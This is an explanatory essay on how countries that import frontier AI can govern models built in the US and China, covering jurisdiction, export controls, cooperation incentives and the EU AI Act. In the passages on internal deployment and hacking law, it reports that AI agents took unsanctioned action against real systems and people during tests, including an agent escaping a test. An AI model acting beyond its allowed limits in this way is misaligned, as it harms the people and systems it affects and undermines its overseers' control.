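# National AI governance and international cooperation when leading AI developers are based overseas

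## Where frontier AI is built and what each government can control

National AI governance is the laws, public agencies and policies through which a government tries to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. This is difficult for most governments that attempt it because the most capable AI models are used nearly everywhere but come from a small number of companies in the United States and China. A regulator in Canberra or Nairobi can visit the bank or hospital that relies on such a model, but the people who decided what to train it on, how to test it and when to release it work in another country, under another government's law.

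Here, an AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Because that level keeps changing, lawmakers who need a fixed threshold often use the amount of computation in training instead. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to determine which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. It counts a jurisdiction as hosting none if, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained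 a model at or above the threshold by 30 July 2026. Computation is only a rough guide to capability, but it allows other people to check the classification.

A developer's home country is where it is based, and that country's government has direct legal power over it. An importing country uses frontier models but hosts few or none of their developers. "Middle power" is a looser term from international relations. In this debate it means an importing country or bloc whose market, expertise or diplomacy gives it some influence. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), lists the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Schwab and colleagues classify countries by their position in the AI economy rather than by wealth, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the countries sampled.

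### Where the developers and their computers are

An often-cited count for 2024 is 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China together and 13 from the rest of the world. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a study of Australia's access to frontier models, still used this count in August 2026. Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), has a later count. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, covers computing power.

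| Measure | Date | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting-edge models released (ECFR) | 2024 | 73, with China | in the US figure | 13 |
| Notable models released (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 50 | 30 | 9 in the places listed |
| Performance of AI chip clusters (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| AI computing power added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

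South Korea produced five of the nine models from elsewhere in 2025, and Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong produced one each. The drop from 13 to 9 is weak evidence of a trend, because the two counts may rest on different lists and releases fell in all the major regions that year. "Notable" is also a wider category than "frontier", since the dataset's curators choose models by hand and can include one because it is highly cited.

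Merchant holds that every model at the true frontier was American, with Chinese models some months behind. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model's lead at only 2.7% in March 2026, so how far China trails depends considerably on the date and the measure. No source in this literature places a third country level with either the United States or China.

The computing figures record where chips are, not who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, wherever the buildings stood. The Chinese share is uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems in a rather opaque sector. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median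 estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total through 2025, but the top of its range is more than five times the bottom. If China's true share is higher than the figures show, the share left for everyone else is even smaller.

Taiwan imports frontier AI, but it supplies chips that both leading AI countries need. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. This gives Taiwan some control over an input to frontier models, but no say in how an American company tests the model it trains on those chips.

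### Britain, France and Canada

Britain is a home country for part of a frontier developer, but it is in the position of an importing country for most of the decisions that the developer's owner takes. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Alphabet, a Californian holding company set up a year later, now owns both. Britain's role is hard to see in Stanford HAI's statistics, because the tally by company counts DeepMind's research under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025, while the tally by country gives Britain one. British officials can enter the London offices and British courts can bind the people who work there, but the parent company decides where the weights are stored, which products carry the model and how much of the work stays in London.

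France has full legal power over Mistral AI in Paris, and Canada has the same power over Cohere in Toronto. Both companies train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the 10²⁶ threshold on estimated computation. Merchant thinks they are falling further behind and turning towards services for businesses. Mistral's position could change, as Epoch AI's list of planned computing sites includes a one-gigawatt campus in France, tentatively scheduled for 2028, with Mistral as its user. For now, a French rule for Mistral would not affect the American models that French companies also use.

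### One model, four stages

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a frontier model, and a year later a bank in Melbourne uses it to answer customers' questions.

Training takes weeks or months in large data centres, and it settles most of what the model will be able to do. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and every product built on the model inherits the result. At this stage, the US Congress could require a licence, a US agency with the right mandate could send inspectors or order a halt, and a prosecutor could punish a breach. California already imposes duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. The Australian government has none of these powers and depends on what the companies choose to publish. They have been publishing less.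 Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest models.

The United States is the only country whose government could compel an American developer during training, but at federal level it has mostly chosen to seek voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on "super intelligence", his administration's new official name for AI. The order places no obligations on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou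 inteligenci?* (2026), a report by the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

Australia's position would improve if the company trained its model in an Australian data centre, which Merchant would like to see. Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents and lets the government intervene in serious ones. But Australia would have this leverage only if it rarely used it because, as Merchant also argues, Washington would have to trust the host country not to use its jurisdiction against American interests.

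Internal deployment follows training, often before any customer sees the model. The company uses the model for its own programming, research and tests. This stage is easy to overlook because there is no product yet, but harm can still occur. Schwab and colleagues cite July 2026 reports in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers described AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. American authorities have the same powers over this stage as over training, but Australia has no product to recall and no customer to question. If an agent breaks into a computer in Sydney, Australian police can open a case afterwards, but they will need American help to get much further.

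How much control a government has over a released model depends on the form of release. In 2025 the most common form was access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers; Stanford HAI counts 45 of 95 notable models in that group. The developer can switch off such a model at any time, and its home government can order it to. For example, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the US Commerce Department required the developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not cut off only foreign persons, so it shut the models off for every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access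 After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Commerce Department ended the measure on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures.

A single letter from one ministry made a frontier model unavailable in every country for eighteen days. Merchant takes the episode as proof that Washington has both the legal standing and the political will to rank countries by access. One short measure, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding, is weak evidence of political will. The legal standing is also open to some doubt, as the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared. The episode is still strong evidence that Washington has the practical power to cut off access.

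When a model is released, an importing government can also forbid its sale within the country or set conditions for the sale. This power works best on a company that wants access to the market. It does not help a government that wants a model it lacks. Merchant reports that Anthropic first offered its Mythos Preview model to the US government and a handful of mostly American firms, and that Australian organisations gained access later.

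The second most common form of release in 2025 was open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download and run it. Once copies have spread, neither the home country nor the importing country can recall them, but both can still pursue people who misuse a copy on their territory.

At the last stage, the bank in Melbourne puts the model to work, and the Australian authorities now have the stronger position. They can inspect the bank, make its licence depend on how it tests the system, order it to stop using the model, and fine it. Courts can convict a criminal who uses the model for fraud. But the authorities cannot get the model retrained, because the bank has no means of doing that and the company that does is in San Francisco. If the bank's requests run through an American-owned data centre in Sydney, the US government may still be able to direct the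 cloud company that operates it. Australia could resist under its own law, though Merchant sees no guarantee that it would win.

Existing law closely follows this distribution of power. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, laws place duties mainly on the businesses, buyers and platforms that use AI. Prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement tends to come only after harm has occurred. The only jurisdiction they found that requires model developers to evaluate their models is the EU, under its AI Act.

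### Making a rule and enforcing it

The Australian parliament can still pass a law about conduct in San Francisco. Under international law, a state's power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) can extend to conduct abroad, but its power to compel obedience to them by search, seizure, arrest or closure (enforcement jurisdiction) normally stops at the border unless the other state consents.

The classic authority on applying national law to acts abroad is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer who had been on watch, and France protested. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey. It held that states have wide freedom to apply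 their laws to acts abroad but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. Lawyers have since read that freedom more narrowly and look for a real connection between the state and the conduct. One such connection is a substantial effect on the state's own territory. American courts developed this basis for regulating foreign conduct, known as the effects doctrine, in competition cases from the 1940s onwards.

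On that basis, Australia could probably require any developer whose model Australians use to test the model for certain dangers before release. If the developer ignored the law, Australia's power to enforce it would depend on whether the developer had staff, assets or customers in the country. Australia could fine a subsidiary in Sydney, seize money in an Australian account or forbid Australian banks to buy the service. Turkey could similarly try the French officer because he had come into a Turkish port. Against a company with none of these ties, a fine would have little effect without American help, and courts seldom collect another state's regulatory penalties. The US Commerce Department didn't need another country's help in June because the company was in the United States.

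An importing country could respond in three ways to decisions made outside its territory. It could act together with other governments, on the view that its own rules will always come too late or not reach far enough. It could rely on the size of a national or regional market to make foreign developers follow that market's rules. Or it could largely give up on influencing those developers and work instead on withstanding harm, securing access to the models and building some capability at home.

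## The case that importing countries need international cooperation

The case for cooperating with other governments starts from the fact that frontier models can do harm outside the countries where companies build them. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, wrote on Facebook on 22 September 2026 that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He was explaining why Singapore had joined the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a joint statement that neither the United States nor China signed.

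Wong's conclusion does not follow from the crossing of borders alone. Influenza crosses borders too, and a country can still do a lot about it with its own vaccines and hospitals. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Serious harm from a frontier model can reach people outside the developer's home country.
2. The choices that largely set the risk occur during development, in the home country.
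3. An importing country cannot inspect or stop that work by its own authority.
4. People abroad hold the knowledge that the importing country needs.
5. The home government lacks sufficient reason to protect foreigners.

Therefore an importing country needs the cooperation of other governments to protect its own people adequately.

Few people who make this case state all five premises, but the conclusion depends on each of them. For example, if the developers' home government already had enough reason to protect foreigners, an importing country could rely on it to do so.

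### Harm that starts elsewhere

Suppose a criminal group overseas uses a model from San Francisco to help make a pathogen, and the resulting epidemic reaches Australia. Australia's own rules for the model would make no difference, even if the government had banned it from every bank and hospital in the country. The Toda Peace Institute uses a similar example in its criticism of a proposed coalition of democracies, arguing that a biological weapon made with a frontier model's help threatens people whichever side their government is on.

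The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how a single fault or security hole in an AI model can cause failures in hospitals, banks and schools across many countries, because they rely on the same few models.

Other harms occur mostly where people use the model. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African countries and the wider Global South mostly consume frontier models but may bear a disproportionate share of the risks. Its examples are fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, disruption of work, and automated decisions based on foreign data and assumptions. Some of these support the case for international cooperation better than others: a cyberattack can come from anywhere, but if a lender in Nairobi turns customers away because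 of a biased model, the Kenyan authorities can deal with the lender.

McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a submission to the Australian government, distinguish between risk that arises from using AI in a particular application and risk that is present in the model before anyone applies it. They think existing consumer, privacy and industry laws, with updates, can mostly handle the risk from applications. The case for international cooperation is mainly about the risk already in the model.

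### Why development matters

McCalman and colleagues also give the fullest argument for focusing on development. Developers train a frontier model with more computing power, and it gains capabilities that they mostly did not design and could not predict. Testing can miss a dangerous capability because nobody can try every prompt, and a user may bring it out after release. On this view, the only sure protection is to ensure during development that the model has no such capability. Australia already takes this approach to medicines, nuclear material and genetically modified organisms, controlling both their production and their use.

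Some evidence suggests that work during development can prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which developers kept models from learning about biological threats by filtering the training data. But the report also cites evidence that changes made after a model's initial training can introduce new risks. In one study, a little further training to make language models sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their scores on standard tests stayed similar. A company that adapts a model for its own customers could create a similar danger, and the government of the country where it operates can regulate that company.

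No one can yet give the assurance that McCalman and colleagues want, because tests before release do not anticipate every failure. Their premise holds better for capabilities such as help with weapons or hacking than for behaviour that depends on how a product uses the model. Anton Leicht criticises this premise in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He argues that safety advocates assume the critical risks come from development, conclude that they must influence Washington and Beijing, and so neglect making deployment go well in their own countries.

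### Authority and knowledge

Schwab and colleagues write that each country without a frontier developer must govern models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". This slightly overstates the problem, because some countries do have digital services taxes. American technology lobbies complain about these taxes to US trade negotiators, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank. But neither a tax nor a condition of sale lets a government halt a training run overseas.

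Most importing countries are also too small to get far by persuasion. "Canada is too small by itself to have an influence," Bengio told a Montreal conference, as Hemmadi reported in *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone* (2025). The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that "no middle power can meaningfully shift AI governance alone." An unnamed policy adviser at a closed meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 predicted that "nothing would happen" if the prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Days earlier, by contrast, the US government's letter to Anthropic had led the company to shut off two models worldwide.

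Importing countries lack knowledge about advanced AI systems partly because developers publish only some of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up in training and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they have released, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An importing country cannot easily train a comparable model to study, because that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. On the current trend, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

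Chatham House, a British think tank, says that governments lack the computing resources, technical expertise and legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently or compel disclosure. Even Britain's well-respected AI Security Institute depends on the companies' goodwill. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release, a first for a major model.

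Much of this is true of the US government as well, but Congress could change that with a law.

### What the home government gains and loses

The premise about the home government's motives is the hardest to establish. Bengio's lecture slides list reasons why governments do too little about AI risk, including powerful lobbies, competition between countries and the "externality of global cost of risks", where an externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* applies the point to American deregulation and expects that fewer risks will be dealt with "at their source: the frontier labs" as a result. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* expects the American and Chinese governments to restrict access to their countries' models for economic and strategic reasons as well as for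 safety.

Chatham House makes this case most strongly, claiming that the United States has "no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements" because it can regulate at home if it chooses. That reason explains why Washington might avoid a treaty, but it doesn't show that Washington will leave foreigners unprotected. If Congress required a safeguard in a model to protect Americans, the safeguard would usually protect Australians too, because they use the same model.

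Much therefore depends on whether the home country would act for its own sake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs the home country 30 and averts expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) of 100, of which 25 would fall at home and 75 abroad. The world as a whole would gain 70, but the home country would lose 5, so a government that considers only its own citizens would not adopt it.

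A payment could change the home country's decision. Suppose the harm of 75 falls equally on fifteen importing countries, 5 on each. None would pay for the safeguard alone, because that would mean spending more than 5 to avoid a harm of 5. But if each pays 1, the home country and all fifteen importing countries come out ahead. Each importing country would do better still if the other fourteen paid and it did not, so they need an arrangement among themselves as well as one with the home country.

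A shared rule works when a second home country faces the same choice about its own developer. Suppose that 20 units of the harm each developer causes abroad fall on the other home country. Each government loses if it alone requires a safeguard, but both gain if both do. Each is still tempted to quietly skip its own safeguard while the other complies, so proposals for shared rules usually include a way to check compliance.

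Importing countries could also act together and refuse to admit models without the safeguard. If sales to them are worth 12 to the home country, it loses less by adopting the safeguard than by losing the sales. A single country whose market is worth 1 could not create this incentive. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the importing countries, which would lose the use of the model and still be exposed to harm that starts elsewhere.

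| Situation (invented numbers) | Home country's result if it adopts | Its result if it declines | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 25 − 30 = −5 | 0 | Declines |
| Fifteen countries pay 1 each | 25 − 30 + 15 = +10 | 0 | Adopts |
| Shared rule, and the second home country complies | 25 + 20 − 30 = +15 | 0 if the other then withdraws, +20 if it does not | Adopts if it expects checks |
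| Market condition | 25 − 30 = −5 | −12 | Adopts |
| No cooperation, but 40 of the harm falls at home | 40 − 30 = +10 | 0 | Adopts |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which McCalman and colleagues cite as a highly successful precedent, used all three devices against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It set a common timetable for cutting them, restricted trade in them with countries outside the agreement and later added a fund to help poorer countries with the cost.

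In the last row of the table, the home country adopts the safeguard without encouragement, and everyone else gets protection worth 60 without giving anything in return. A home country with enough at stake can control the externalities alone, so *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes too far when it claims that coordination as wide as the externalities is "the only way to effectively control those externalities".

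The total harm matters as much as the home country's share. If the expected harm were 1,000 and only 4% of it fell at home, roughly the American share of the world's population, the home country would again expect to lose 40 and would again adopt the safeguard. The premise is therefore weakest for the largest catastrophes, which advocates of cooperation fear most. This reasoning assumes that the home government believes the estimate, but Mondaq reports that President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. A government that fears falling behind a rival may also put the safeguard's cost well above 30.

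A home government that protects its own people may still choose safeguards that are too weak for everyone else. Suppose a stricter safeguard would cost another 30 and avert a further 60 of harm, 40% of it at home. The home country would decline because it would avoid only 24 of harm, even though the world would gain a net 30. A modest version of the premise is therefore more secure, namely that the home government will probably do less than the rest of the world would want, even if it does a good deal.

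### National law: insufficient or nearly useless?

Some people conclude from this argument that national law is necessary but insufficient. Others draw the stronger conclusion that national law is nearly useless and that an importing country should put almost all its effort into diplomacy.

*AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), an editorial in the Emirati newspaper The National, argues that neither the benefits nor the risks of AI will stay within "national borders or single-nation regulations". The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that middle powers "already have more leverage than they are using", though it sounds pessimistic about any one of them acting alone. Middle powers could apply human rights law to automated decisions, labour law to management by algorithm and competition law to the concentration of cloud computing, and demand auditable systems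 in government contracts. The Centre warns that countries which align internationally while weakening protections at home would undermine the whole effort.

Bengio takes a similar position. At the Montreal conference where he called Canada too small, he also asked for rules that make developers disclose their models' capabilities and risks and have independent auditors or insurers assess them. In earlier comments to an American advisory committee, he asked for rapid national regulation and for negotiations on an international instrument. McCalman and colleagues write that an exclusively national approach "isn't sufficient", and recommend Australian standards, verification and enforcement that would fit a global scheme. Schwab and colleagues think countries can close gaps in their own law before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

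The Ottawa adviser's remark that "nothing would happen" comes closest to the strong reading, but it was about a call to pause AI development, which is about the hardest thing for Canada to bring about. The remark is weak evidence about whether Canadian law can control how a Canadian hospital uses a model.

These sources support the weak reading. The strong reading also has a problem, because a group of importing countries has no police or courts apart from those of its members, so each member has to carry out the group's agreements through national law. If national law were nearly useless, combining the laws of twenty countries would not be much better. Cooperation can only help if each country's powers have some effect, which then grows with the size of the combined market and the number of people who can test models.

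### Four forms of cooperation

Governments can cooperate in ways that range from exchanging test results to signing a treaty with inspectors. The form they need depends on which premise they are trying to address.

Importing countries can learn more about AI developed overseas by sharing information with other governments. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a memorandum with Britain under which the two countries' AI safety institutes aim to share information on new capabilities, risks and testing methods. The UK government also expects it to allow staff exchanges. Such sharing is inexpensive and doesn't need the US government's consent, but Britain can only pass on what the companies have shown it or what its own staff have found.

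Joint testing addresses the lack of knowledge more directly and partly makes up for the missing power to inspect. The Australian and British institutes plan joint research on measuring and testing risks, and support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links national institutes. Countries that could not each afford a good laboratory can share one. A developer may also prefer one set of tests that many governments accept over separate demands from each. But testers who find a danger still need someone with the power to act on it. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks that power.

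Importing countries cannot stop AI work abroad, but by aligning their rules they can influence it indirectly, through conditions on market access like the one in the example above. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives would write conditions into trade agreements and AI partnerships, including on workers' rights and data. Alignment also protects smaller countries. As *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out, developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, so a country that sets unusual conditions alone could be left without the model.

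A binding agreement addresses the incentive problem because each government accepts a burden on the condition that others do too. If the home country joins, the agreement can also address the lack of authority, since that country can agree to admit inspectors. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a Canadian proposal, would add a safety protocol that could include a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. The protocol could start with a core group but should eventually apply to every country.

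Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from national rules instead. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would harmonise and monitor those rules, and only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This scheme would restrict access to chips, whereas LaForge and Orr would restrict access to customers. It would put more pressure on countries that buy their chips abroad than on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips.

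Harm would still cross borders under any of these arrangements. An agreement among importing countries alone would leave its members exposed to harm from any developer that could do without their markets.

### Whether a treaty is necessary, and whether anyone can get one

The five premises don't require a treaty. In the invented example, a payment needs little more than a contract, and a market condition needs only similar laws in enough countries. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that networks of separate bodies can respond to the pace of AI better than a single central institution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open where coordination is necessary and what form it should take. It lists drawbacks that advocates tend to pass over: coordination limits sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules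 and can involve very long negotiations. The main attraction of a treaty is that it can bind the home country, but only if that country signs.

The argument also shows only that importing countries need cooperation, and they may be unable to get it. Foreign Policy's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) compares AI with nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, twelve years after the first American bomb, and began serious work against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968. By then, five more countries had the bomb. The article concludes that frontier developers and their home governments must take responsibility in the meantime. This offers little reassurance to an importing country that believes the home government has too little reason to protect it.

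Chatham House considers binding coordination difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions. In its view, China cannot accept outside access to the weights and training of its models, and serious cooperation may come only after a crisis. The deadlock has eased a little. On 20 September 2026, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times, though talks fall far short of inspections. A government in Canberra or Nairobi that accepts all five premises would still have to decide what to do in the years before any agreement exists.

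## The case for national and regional rules that reach abroad

AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, thinks governments can act on AI risk now, with laws they already have. Its managing director, Matthias Spielkamp, was responding to the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, whose signatories want independent experts to test new models before release and UN members to consider a global body that would set binding standards and carry out inspections. According to cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site, Spielkamp welcomed the effort but said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the US government to consistently enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and to make developers liable. He expects the irresponsible conduct would soon stop if executives faced prison or their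 companies faced fines in the billions.

An importing country can't do all of this alone, because it can't make US prosecutors act. It can apply its own hacking laws when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its territory, but such laws usually require intent. The Convention on Cybercrime, which many of them follow, covers only intentional access, so a developer whose agent escaped from a test could argue that nobody at the company intended this. European legislation is the more promising part of Spielkamp's proposal, because the EU's AI Act contains duties meant for such developers.

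The Act relies on the idea that a government with a large enough market can make foreign developers accept conditions of entry without any other government's consent. Other importing countries could take the same approach. People who hold this view can agree that harm crosses borders and that developers make the main choices abroad, but they think an importing country still has some power over those choices.

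### The AI Act's rules for foreign developers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which it defines as models able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 2, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers any company that puts a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies that provide AI systems, including finished products built on GPAI models, if people use the output in the EU. A company in San Francisco therefore can't avoid the Act by running its product from a data centre in Virginia.

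A developer from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. Article 54 of the Act requires the representative to check the developer's technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, but the representative cannot change the model.

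Every GPAI developer must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. They must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, treats these duties as a chain in which evaluations produce claims about risk, documents allow regulators to check the claims, and incident reports show what the evaluations missed.

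The Act states the duties in broad terms, and a Code of Practice fills in the detail. The Code came out in July 2025 after nearly a year of drafting, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the Act still binds companies that refuse. Under Article 55, a developer that hasn't signed and has a model with systemic risk must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. By August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed and Google had promised to, but Meta had not.

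The European think tank interface notes that the Code's transparency chapter exempts models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose a systemic risk. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Code is the main regional alternative to international cooperation, but Bengio, a leading advocate of such cooperation, was one of the chairs who drafted the safety and security chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

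A developer that follows the safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published, calls them non-negotiable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer identifies the risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable before it releases a model in the EU or updates it significantly. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. The result also determines whether the company continues to develop or use the model, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

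The company itself makes this judgement, which is worrying if it is racing a competitor. But it must send the AI Office a report on the model, so officials can question its reasoning.

Only the Commission enforces the GPAI rules. It works through the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risky model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, the date given in Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Under Articles 91 to 93, officials can now demand documents and evaluate a model themselves, with access to its source code if necessary. They can also ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

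A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if it withholds information or ignores a request, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. For a developer with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is a fixed €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could lose 15% of it. Freshfields reads the rule as counting the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, if a developer with a turnover of €2 billion belonged to a group with €300 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €9 billion instead of €60 million.

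The GPAI rules thus allow Spielkamp's fines in the billions, but only for groups with a turnover above about €33 billion, and Article 101 does not provide for prison. The developer may worry more about losing EU sales than about a fine. If the company with €20 billion in turnover made a quarter of its sales in the EU, withdrawing its models there would cost it €5 billion in sales every year.

### Why companies might follow European rules elsewhere

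These powers directly protect only people in the EU. Someone in Nairobi benefits if developers also apply the European standard to the models they sell in Kenya. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of spread the Brussels effect. It needs no change in Kenyan law, because it happens when companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes it from EU law applying directly to foreign companies and from other parliaments copying EU law.

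In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung thought such an effect particularly likely among large US technology companies with "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. They were writing two years before the EU adopted the Act and focused more on applications than on the underlying models, so Bradford's five conditions need to be tested again for frontier models.

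The first condition is a large market. Christoph puts the EU's at 450 million consumers, but a developer cares about the profit it would lose by leaving. If computing power is scarce, a company that left Europe could sell some of the freed capacity elsewhere, so it would lose less than its European sales suggest. Developers also don't always hurry to sell their best models abroad, as Anthropic's first release of Mythos Preview showed. The EU's market is probably large enough for ordinary commercial models, but this is less certain for the most capable ones.

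The EU also needs the capacity to make and apply its rules, and it is far ahead of other importing jurisdictions in this. Schwab and colleagues counted 31 public bodies in their sample that were created specifically for AI. Only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and one that exists only in a Kenyan bill. But legal powers are of limited use without skilled staff. Christoph writes that qualified evaluators are scarce and that test methods are advancing faster than the standards needed to compare results. When he wrote in February 2026, the criteria for a serious incident were still partly unspecified.

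The rules must also be strict enough that a company which follows them will probably meet other countries' standards, as *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* explains. The AI Act goes further than California's law, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. But a developer that complies with the AI Act still has to do more to comply with California's law. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026), which found that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU rules. Leicht is unsure that the EU's transparency rules add enough to California's to justify the effort.

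Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of the rules can't move away. A developer can't move Europe's consumers to a country with looser rules, the way an investor can move money. Extra testing is also unlikely to reduce demand for frontier models much, since European businesses have few substitutes at home.

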